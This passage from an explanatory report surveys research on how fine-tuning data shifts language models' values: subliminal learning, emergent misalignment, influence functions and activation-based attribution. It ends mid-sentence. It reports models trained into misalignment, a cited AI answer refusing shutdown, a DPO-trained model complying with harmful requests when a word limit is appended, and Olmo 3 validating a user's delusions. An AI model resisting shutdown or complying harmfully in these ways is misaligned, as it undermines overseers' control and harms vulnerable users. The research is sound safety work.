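2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter discards any output that isn't a plain list of numbers.
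3. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on those lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In the control run, the student trains on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the effect with this control and extended it to politicians. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers after training on the control numbers, and in about 78 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher told to love him.

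*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability that a student begins its answer with a given animal. Selected results show how uneven the effect is.

| Student and animal | Before training | After neutral numbers | After numbers from a teacher that loves the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, eagle | 0.5% | 0.4% | 51.6% |
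| Qwen2.5-7B, panda | 16.6% | 17.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wolf | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dog | 10.2% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, dragon | 12.2% | 12.1% | 15.0% |

Some preferences did not transfer, and the preference for dogs reversed. Van der Weijden and colleagues also found reversals in Qwen, for elephants, dogs and tigers, and almost no effect in Ministral 8B. Training on animal numbers also cut the share of Qwen's replies that simply named an animal, as requested, from about 99 to about 50 per cent.

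Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists of numbers from neutral ones, but it scored only 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Subliminal learning reliably occurs only when the teacher and the student start from the same model, so the lists must carry something that only such a student picks up. Because of this requirement, Google DeepMind thought subliminal learning was an unlikely source of Gemini's traits.

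The effect also depends on how the student model is trained. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all parameters. At the best rank, Qwen's preference for wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but only if the test used the same system prompt as the training. With an empty system prompt, the rate was 12.9 per cent.

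A post on the forum LessWrong disputes that the rank is decisive, reporting that more unique training examples help the trait to transfer and that high ranks need far more of them than low ranks. The dependence on the prompt is harder to dismiss, and it limits the danger in practice, since a company's own system prompt would rarely match the one in the training data. Yanagisawa and colleagues also could not reliably pass on misalignment in this way. The evidence from small open models is therefore much stronger for preferences and answering styles than for harmful behaviour.

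### Four explanations and their predictions

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these results, some starting from emergent misalignment and others from subliminal learning. Each makes predictions beyond its original experiment.

| Explanation | What the model learns | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | What kind of author would have written the data | The same content has a different effect if it suggests a different author |
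| Ordinary learning | The trained behaviour, which carries over to similar prompts | The change fades as prompts become less like the training data |
| Log-linear account | The sum of many slight pushes in one direction | Unrelated examples can produce a behaviour if they favour it on balance, even in a different model |
| Steering vector | The shift that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations | A trait transfers only if a single shift can produce it |

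### A persona or ordinary learning

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, fine-tuning data is evidence about what that character is like. Someone who hides security holes in a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too, but the same isn't true of someone who writes them for a course. Someone who uses the bird names of 1850 probably lives in 1850. This account fits the first two experiments well but has trouble explaining the third, because a list of numbers contains no recognisable sign of its author's favourite animal.

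Evidence from inside the models supports part of this account. OpenAI found a pattern in a model's activations that it labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the characters come from pretraining.

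Nadaf located such an activation pattern before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the original model on identical responses twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations between the two runs was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing the pattern throughout a harmful fine-tuning run lowered misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers.

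The removal result is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, and a model that learns nothing from harmful examples will not generalise from them. Adding the pattern is better evidence, since it shows that a character already present in the model is enough to produce harmful answers. Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data did more damage when it was spread over four subjects. The persona account predicts this, because bad behaviour in several subjects is stronger evidence of a bad character.

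Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment can be explained without a change in the model's character. They took 822 real user prompts that could be answered harmfully and measured how far the original model's activations on each one were from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, distance and harm had an average rank correlation of −0.73, meaning that the fine-tuned models tended to answer more harmfully when the original model's activations on a prompt were closer to that average. The correlation was only −0.07 for models without the harmful training.

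The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the model layer that performed best. Predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The correlation still held for the insecure code, where the closer prompts were not more open-ended.

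In an experiment that is easier to interpret, they rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent. If the model were only inferring an author's character, the same content should have had about the same effect in either format. The effect weakened in both directions, so defenders of the persona account can't explain the result just by saying that a careless function is weaker evidence of malice than a careless answer to a patient.

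Li and colleagues also question whether all these models learn the same kind of misalignment. They compared the internal directions that separate harmful from harmless answers in versions of Olmo trained on different data. The directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Nadaf found a shared direction in separately trained models, but the three published models in that study had all been trained on bad advice, so the results don't conflict.

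Their last argument against a persona is less convincing. They told the original models to act evil and found that distance no longer predicted harm, with an average correlation of −0.08. But that average combines correlations ranging from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo. In Olmo, distance predicted harm about as well under the evil prompt as after fine-tuning on insecure code (−0.65), so in that model the test doesn't distinguish a persona from ordinary learning.

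*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rises steadily as the model fits its training data more closely. This is consistent with ordinary learning, but also with a persona that becomes more likely with each example. The two explanations may largely describe different parts of one process, in which the model learns a character during pretraining and fine-tuning makes that character most likely to appear on prompts like those in the training data. If so, a test with a few questions in a different format could miss most of the change.

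### Many small correlations

The log-linear account aims to explain all such effects with one mechanism. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. For a system prompt $s$, a user prompt $p$ and a response $r$,

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r), \phi(s) \rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers that represents the system prompt, $\psi(p,r)$ is a list that represents the training example, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. About 10,000 entries are enough for a good approximation. If $\varnothing$ stands for an empty system prompt, the link between an example and the behaviour that $s$ describes is

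$$\Delta_{p,r} = \log P(r \mid s,p) - \log P(r \mid p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\, \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing) \rangle$$

A positive score means the response is more likely from a model that follows the system prompt. Most examples have nothing to do with owls, but nearly all have a slightly positive or negative score for loving owls. Fine-tuning combines the effects of all the examples, so the model drifts towards loving owls if their total score is positive enough.

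Suppose each of 10,000 lists has an invented score of 0.02, meaning that an owl-loving model is 2 per cent more likely to write it. This is too small to notice in a single list, but the scores add up to 200. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 2 in either direction. A teacher that loves owls produces positive scores more often than negative ones because its system prompt shaped every list.

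The account predicts that ordinary data can have hidden effects without any such teacher. For preference data, the relevant score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. For most values, these differences roughly cancel out across a whole dataset such as UltraFeedback, but they may not cancel out in a subset. Aden-Ali and colleagues used this score to choose subsets of ordinary preference data, and models trained on them answered in a language that did not occur in the data or expressed a preference never mentioned there. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds the necessary control by comparing selected subsets with random subsets of the same data. Those selected for sycophancy made several student models more sycophantic than the random ones did. A developer who filters a preference dataset for quality could in principle shift a model's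 values this way by accident, though these experiments don't show how often that happens.

The weak point is the assumption that $\psi$ is roughly the same in all models. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes based on a talk by one of the paper's authors, state this as part of a working hypothesis, along with the claim that fine-tuning changes $\phi(\varnothing)$ but hardly changes $\psi$. A shared $\psi$ would explain why the selected preference data works across model families. But if $\psi$ were shared for all text, fine-tuning on lists of numbers should also transfer preferences between different models, and it generally doesn't.

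### The steering-vector account

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why numbers behave differently. A steering vector is a fixed shift that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They measured the average shift that the teacher's system prompt causes:

$$v_{teacher} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{trait}, x) - h(s_{neutral}, x)\right]$$

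where $h$ stands for the model's activations, $x$ is a request for numbers, and the two system prompts either state the preference or don't. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers caused a similar shift in the student, and training on neutral numbers did not.

They then tested whether the shift causes the transfer. When they removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference, even though the teacher's system prompt was still in place. When they added the shift to a teacher without such a prompt, students picked up the preference. Undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed over half of the effect, leaving the rest unexplained. Together, these tests are stronger evidence than a correlation.

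The account also predicts which preferences transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added each animal's shift to an untrained model and recorded how often the model named that animal. In Qwen, these rates had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the rates in students trained on numbers. The shifts for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untrained model, and none of these preferences transferred.

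Transfer between different models fails because the same preference changes each model's numbers differently. Adding Qwen's own shift made Qwen better at predicting the numbers its teacher had written. Adding OLMo's shift for the same trait made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, so training an OLMo student on those numbers would not push it toward the trait. Words probably carry more of what models have in common, which would reconcile this finding with the log-linear results on preference data. Blank and colleagues agree with Nief and colleagues that numbers pass on preferences only when the student trains a small set of added parameters. With the selected preference data, however, the LessWrong post reports that the effect grows with the rank of the added parameters, so training more parameters does not reliably prevent it.

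### Preferences that moved without an intended trait

All of these explanations assume that the data caused the change. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that animal preferences also moved when the data carried no intended trait. They tracked five models throughout training on either numbers or worked solutions to school mathematics problems, both generated by a teacher model with no stated preference. Training on the neutral mathematics solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B's probability of answering "dog" from 19.9 to 11.0 per cent.

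Preferences that were strong at the start fluctuated the most during neutral training. Across combinations of model and animal, the correlation between the starting probability and the standard deviation of that probability over training was 0.83 for mathematics (40 combinations) and 0.87 for numbers (60 combinations). The starting probability predicted how much a preference fluctuated, but not whether it rose or fell. Based on the fitted slopes, an animal that starts at 20 per cent has a standard deviation about 1.5 percentage points higher than one that starts near zero in training on mathematics, but only 0.3 points higher in training on numbers.

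This pattern may be partly arithmetic. If training shifts the log-odds of an answer by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. That is $0.16\,\delta$ for an animal at 20 per cent and $0.01\,\delta$ for one at 1 per cent, so the same shift in log-odds looks about 16 times as large for the first animal. The correlation could therefore appear even if strong preferences are not especially fragile. Researchers face the same problem either way, because they usually report changes in percentage points.

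Two results from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, show that a comparison without a control can mislead. Its probability of answering "dog" fell from 16.0 to 13.1 per cent after training on mathematics solutions from a teacher with a preference for dogs, but neutral solutions lowered it to 12.8 per cent, so the teacher's preference had almost no effect. Its probability of answering "wolf" rose from 3.6 to 9.0 per cent after training on solutions from a teacher with a preference for wolves, but neutral solutions raised it to 5.0 per cent, which accounts for about a quarter of the increase. The control makes little difference to large effects. Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "wolf" rose from 3.1 to 56.6 per cent after training on the solutions of a teacher with that preference, and fell to 2.7 per cent after training on neutral ones.

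The choice of control also matters. A model's own neutral numbers are close to what it would have written anyway, so training on them barely changes its preferences. Yanagisawa and colleagues also trained on purely random numbers, which lowered Qwen2.5-7B's probability of answering "dog" from 10.2 to 2.1 per cent, almost as far as the dog-loving teacher's numbers did (1.8 per cent). The apparent reversal for dogs may therefore come from training on unfamiliar numbers of any kind. This can't explain the rise for pandas, because random numbers lowered the probability of answering "panda".

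These experiments tested preferences for animals, not political or moral views, but the same arithmetic applies to any share of answers, and swings can be largest when the share is near 50 per cent. The share of supportive answers in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment can therefore fluctuate more than the share for an animal the model rarely names. Without a neutral run for comparison, ordinary fluctuation could plausibly account for some of Alpaca's small increase in support, but it is much less likely to explain WildChat's large increase in neutral answers. When training stops can also affect a small result, since some preferences in Yanagisawa and colleagues' runs spiked and then fell back before the end.

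## Tracing a changed value back to training examples

A control run can show that a dataset changed a model's values, but not which of its examples did so. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model many times on different parts of the data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this for small image classifiers. They trained 300,000 copies, each on a random half of 50,000 images, and fitted a weight for every image. The weights predicted the output of classifiers trained on new random halves, with a correlation above 0.99. Each copy took 17 seconds to train on one chip, but fine-tuning a language model can take hours or days, so researchers usually use data attribution methods that estimate an example's effect without retraining.

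### The effect of one training step

Let $B(\theta)$ be a number that measures a behaviour, such as the log-probability of an answer supporting rent control, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the model's loss on a training example $z$. The gradient of each, written $\nabla B$ or $\nabla L(z)$, has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the number changes as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss, so a step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters against the gradient:

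$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(z)$$

For a small step, the behaviour then changes by about

$$B(\theta') - B(\theta) \approx \nabla B \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\, \nabla B \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

The dot again means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives their overlap. Because of the minus sign, the behaviour gets stronger when the overlap is negative.

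Suppose a model has only two parameters, $\nabla B$ is (2, −1) and the step size is 0.01.

| Training example (invented data) | Gradient of its loss | Overlap with (2, −1) | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains a lease and praises rent control | (−3, 1) | −7 | +0.07 |
| B: explains a lease and criticises rent control | (1, −2) | +4 | −0.04 |
| C: corrects a spreadsheet formula | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |

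Training on A moves the parameters by (0.03, −0.01), so support changes by 2 × 0.03 + (−1) × (−0.01) = 0.07. Training on C also moves the parameters, but its two effects on support cancel out.

Many papers track the loss on a test answer that shows the behaviour, instead of a score for the behaviour itself. That loss falls as the behaviour gets stronger, which reverses the sign. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a positive overlap then means the training step lowers the loss.

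Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this into a method called TracIn, which adds up the overlaps at $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z,\theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

Here $z'$ is the test answer, and $\theta_i$ and $\eta_i$ are the parameters and step size at checkpoint $i$. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the estimate for single steps correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss. The sum over checkpoints is a rougher estimate, because gradients change between checkpoints.

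### What influence functions add

TracIn follows the path that training took. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how the finished model would differ if one example had counted slightly more or less. Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over the dataset, and a researcher then gives example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum as well, and differentiating that condition gives

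$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dB}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla B^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. In directions where it curves sharply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the dataset, so multiplying by the inverse $H^{-1}$ shrinks the example's effect.

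In the two-parameter model, suppose the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. The influences are then +1.6 for A, −2.2 for B and +1.8 for C. C, the spreadsheet correction, had no effect on support for rent control in a single step, but it now raises support more than A does. This is because the rest of the data greatly reduces C's effect on the first parameter, which lowered support, but leaves most of its effect on the second, which raised it. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, removing C would lower support by about 1.8/1,000, or 0.0018.

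The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with the previous record of 300 million.

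"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" examines an answer in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential pretraining passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene about a ship's computer whose crew is about to leave. Influence was also spread over many passages, which suggests that the models weren't simply repeating memorised text.

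Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions often predict the results of real retraining poorly. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and a large network may have many minima. The estimates therefore describe small adjustments to the finished model better than they describe a new training run. Researchers can partly check the estimates by making a model unlearn the documents with the highest influence scores. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, reports that unlearning the most influential literary documents lowered Olmo 3's score on a test of social reasoning more than unlearning random documents did.

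### Scoring preference pairs by their activations

Calculating a gradient for every training example takes a lot of compute. Comparing activations takes less, and the best test of this method so far used a real side effect of preference training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model than Olmo 3. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After direct preference optimization (DPO), it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95 per cent of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

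To find the pairs responsible, the researchers collected 150 harmful requests of this kind on which the two versions of the model behaved differently. They fed both versions' responses through the SFT model and recorded its activations $a$, averaged over each response. They did the same for the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ in every preference pair. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity of two differences:

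$$v = \mathbb{E}_p\left[a(p, r_{DPO}) - a(p, r_{SFT})\right], \qquad \text{score}_i = \cos\left(v,\; a(x_i, y_{w,i}) - a(x_i, y_{l,i})\right)$$

A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the model's new behaviour differs from its old. Adding $v$ to the SFT model's activations also made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction. The vector therefore captured something specific to this behaviour.

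Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated DPO from the same SFT model. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8 per cent of the 378,000, cut harmful responses to 120 new prompts by 63 per cent. Removing pairs chosen by a language-model judge or a gradient-based method had less effect, although both did better than the activation method when they removed only a few thousand pairs. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

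Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 78 per cent and slightly reduced mathematics performance. Many of these pairs were probably mislabelled originally. In the highest-scored pairs, the chosen response was crude or explicit, often about a real person, and the rejected one was a refusal. GPT-4o had picked the chosen responses by grading them against a rubric, and evidently sometimes graded compliance above refusal.

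The largest reduction, 84 per cent, came from dropping every pair that contained a response from any of four models, out of the 20 that wrote the data. This removed much more data, about 37 per cent of the pairs if the 20 models were equally common. It is also uncertain whether these four models were responsible, since each scoring method picked a different set.

### Attributing a concept instead of one answer

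A single test answer contains much besides the value a researcher cares about. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model's answer that recommends violent revenge but also mentions identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers instead measured each example's influence on a direction $v$ in the activations that represents the trait "evil", they found examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

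The calculation is the same as before, but the behaviour is now $f_v = v \cdot a(x)$, which measures how strongly the activations on a test prompt point along $v$:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla f_v^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

To trace a value, we would set $v$ to a value direction. We can reduce the computation by treating the loss as equally curved in every direction and ignoring how parameters affect activations. This leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, which measures how far training on $z$ pushes the activations along $v$. (The paper omits the minus sign, so using its formula as written would reverse the ranking.) The push runs roughly from the response $y'$ the model would give anyway towards the response $y$ in the data, so the difference between their activations can stand in for the gradient. The version that needs the least computation also drops $y'$ and uses only the activations for $y$.

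| Method | What it computes for each training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on particular test answers | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept influence | Effect on activations along $v$ | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | $v \cdot [a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$ | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | $v \cdot a(x,y)$ | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two rows don't include approximating the Hessian. The two shortcuts don't need a fine-tuned model, so researchers can also use them before training.

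Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes, depending on the dataset. Removing the highest-scored examples and retraining made Qwen2.5-7B substantially less "evil" on every dataset. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make it more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, this raised the model's evil score from about 1 to about 10 on a 100-point scale.

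Concept influence gave the best results for this trait in Qwen, but projection difference did better for sycophancy after training on opinions or medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, probably because a wrong calculation shows no sign of evil. It did best on OpenAssistant, a dataset of real conversations. Training on all the data raised a base model's evil score slightly, from 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Training on the safest 5 per cent raised it only to 0.8 and taught the model to follow instructions just as well.

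### Examples that all look equally bad

Half of the data in Kowal and colleagues' main tests was harmless, so a method could do well just by telling bad examples from good ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, made the task harder by fine-tuning Olmo 3's 7B SFT model on 5,900 examples of career advice that were all bad. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing a random 20 per cent of the examples hardly changed this rate, but removing the most influential 20 per cent lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential 20 per cent raised it to almost 55 per cent. They trained 12 models for each version of the data, so the differences are unlikely to be due to the choice of random seed.

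The scores also distinguished between examples in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten equal groups by score and trained on one group at a time, groups with higher scores generally produced more misalignment. The safety classifier WildGuard captured only part of this order. In a separate test with half good and half bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, and better than influence functions did, but filtering by influence worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard. How harmful an example looks therefore only partly predicts its effect on the model.

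An example's score also depends on the model. Scores from different seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models correlated at mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and the correlations were sometimes negative for career advice. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than filtering it with Olmo's own. A developer who cleans a dataset for one model may therefore have to score it again for another model.

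Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made some advice more influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong answers tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the model less than selecting them by influence score.

### Why Olmo 3 learned to validate a user's psychosis

Even a correct list of influential examples may not explain a changed value. During DPO, Olmo 3 7B learned to validate the delusions of a user with psychosis. The researchers who ranked its values after each training stage used Xiao and Aranguri's activation method to look for the source. In the highest-scoring preference pair, the chosen response complies with the user's request and the rejected one refuses, which fits the change in behaviour.

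But the pair with the lowest score favours refusal. The dataset contained examples favouring refusal and others favouring compliance, and we can't tell from the scores why Olmo 3 learned more from one kind than the other. The user's message may have resembled the prompts in pairs that favour compliance. Or DPO may have taught a general habit of helping instead of refusing, which carried over to a conversation where helping was dangerous.

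The highest-scored examples can't show whether a dataset changed a behaviour, because every behaviour has a highest-scored example, including behaviours that didn't change. Olmo 3's preference dataset contains about 260,000 pairs, according to Goodfire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 6,000 of them push the model towards validating delusions, with an average score of +0.3, and 5,000 push it away, with an average of −0.3. The scores add up to +300. If the two counts were reversed, the total would be −300, yet the ten highest-scored pairs could be the same. OLMo 2 learned the harmful behaviour even though the strongest score against it (−0.63) was further from zero than the strongest score for it (0.59).

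Adding up all the scores would be better than reading the top ten, but the total can also mislead, because the activation score doesn't compare the training example with what the model would have written itself. That comparison was the one that mattered when HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs made Olmo less safe.

Retraining could distinguish between the two explanations. One copy of the model would go through DPO without the pairs about delusions and mental health, and another without an equal number of pairs that reward compliance on other subjects. If the habit survived in the first copy and disappeared in the second, a general tendency to comply would be the better explanation. Ai2 describes researchers making targeted changes of this kind to pairs they had linked to Olmo's greater compliance with harmful requests. Such changes are possible because the individual responses are public.

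### Removing one example or a whole group

Most attribution scores estimate the effect of a small change to one example, while a developer usually wants to remove thousands. Adding up the individual scores assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the data. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption on simple classifiers by removing groups of examples that made up 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training data. The predicted effects ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but they were usually too small.

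One reason is that deleting one of several near-copies may have no effect even if the copies are influential together, as Garima and colleagues point out. The classifiers Koh and colleagues studied were also much simpler than language models and had a single best solution, so the high correlations they found may not carry over.

The career advice was so redundant that training on a random 5 per cent of the examples made Olmo 3 about as misaligned as training on all of them. Removing the most influential 20 per cent still left 16 times as many examples, which helps explain why misalignment fell by only five points. Training on only the low-influence examples also produced a misaligned model. Their scores were low partly because the model learned the same thing more effectively from other examples.

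Examples can also change each other's effects. In Tülu 3, the questions about false inventions did less damage when the data also included questions about true ones. Scoring each example separately can't reveal such interactions, and Paulo and colleagues say their method does not measure them.

### When the behaviour is spread across the dataset

Attribution works best when a limited part of the data causes the behaviour. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They scored all 12,000 examples with several methods. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained.

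| How the researchers chose the 6,000 examples | Share of them that were financial advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| A classifier trained on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

Activation differences found slightly fewer of the bad examples than influence functions, but removing the ones they did find reduced misalignment much more. Evaluating a method therefore requires retraining the model without the examples it finds, not just counting the bad ones.

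The same researchers then applied these methods to habits that Olmo 3 shows after ordinary SFT, such as telling distressed users that their feelings are valid or presenting both sides of an argument. They used a scaled-down version of the training with about 25,000 examples. Removing the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that scored highest for a habit generally reduced it no more than removing the same number at random. The main exception was refusal, which fell when they removed the high-scoring examples and returned when they added such examples to a model trained only on code.

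These results suggest that refusal depends on identifiable examples, while the other habits do not. Training only on coding problems, which didn't involve distressed users or political arguments, also brought out most of those habits. Google DeepMind had similar trouble removing Gemini's traits by deleting SFT examples.

The researchers' best guess is that Olmo 3 had already learned the habits before SFT, from assistant-like text late in pretraining, and that almost any SFT data brings them out. To check this, they repeated the coding experiment from a checkpoint saved before the model had seen that text. Coding data alone then reproduced less of what the full SFT mix taught, as their explanation predicts. If they are right, scoring the SFT examples could not have identified the source of these habits, which is in an earlier training stage.

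## Predicting value changes from a model's internal representations

Data attribution explains a change after it has happened, but a developer choosing between datasets wants to know what each one will change before paying for the training run. The attribution scores that take the least compute could in principle predict this, because they need only the training examples and the model before fine-tuning. Several groups have turned such scores into forecasts for a whole dataset. These forecasts are better than chance at predicting whether a value will rise or fall, but much worse at predicting by how much.

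### From a value direction to a forecast

Chen, Arditi and colleagues set out the usual recipe in 2025. They called their directions persona vectors, because each one represents a character trait in the model's activations. The same procedure works for a value:

1. Find the value direction. System prompts tell the model to answer a set of questions once in favour of the value and once against it. The average activations for the first set of answers minus those for the second give the direction $v$.
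2. Run the model, before any fine-tuning, over the dataset. Record its activations on each training response $y_i$ and on the response $y_i'$ it would have written itself.
3. Measure how much further the training response lies along $v$ than the model's own response does. This is the projection.
4. Average the projections over the dataset.

As a formula, with $a$ for the activations at one layer of the model and $n$ for the number of examples,

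$$v = \mathbb{E}\,[a(x,y^+)] - \mathbb{E}\,[a(x,y^-)], \qquad F_v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\cdot\left[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\right]$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers for and against the value, and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of $v$. For preference data, the chosen response replaces $y_i$ and the rejected response replaces $y_i'$. Chen and colleagues added each layer's candidate direction to the model's activations and picked the layer whose direction changed the model's behaviour most.

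Suppose a company wants to know whether its fine-tuning data will make a cooking assistant thriftier. For simplicity, assume each activation has only two numbers. The activations average (4, 3) for thrifty answers and (1, −1) for extravagant ones, so the difference $v$ is (3, 4). Dividing $v$ by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8).

| Training example (invented data) | Training response | Model's own response | Difference | Projection |
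|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup from leftovers | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | +2.2 |
| Truffle risotto | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | −0.4 |
| White bread | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | +0.4 |

The average difference is +0.73, which points towards more thrift. Comparing with the model's own responses is essential because the model can learn only from the difference. The training responses have an average projection of 2.33, but the model's own responses already average 1.60.

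Even then, a score of +0.73 is not yet a forecast, because a value direction usually contains something besides the value. If the thrifty answers were also better organised, almost any well-written dataset would score above zero for thrift. One remedy is to compare several datasets along the same direction, as Chen and colleagues did. This requires first fine-tuning the same model on some known datasets to learn what a score of 0.73 usually leads to. Another remedy is to score many values on the same dataset and trust only their order.

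The recipe also assumes that a direction keeps representing the same trait during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption with its finding that directions extracted from early pretraining checkpoints still steered the same traits after post-training.

### Feeding a dataset's average into the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do without a value direction. They run the model over the training examples, take its activations at the last token of each one, and average them at every layer to get $h$. They then add this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

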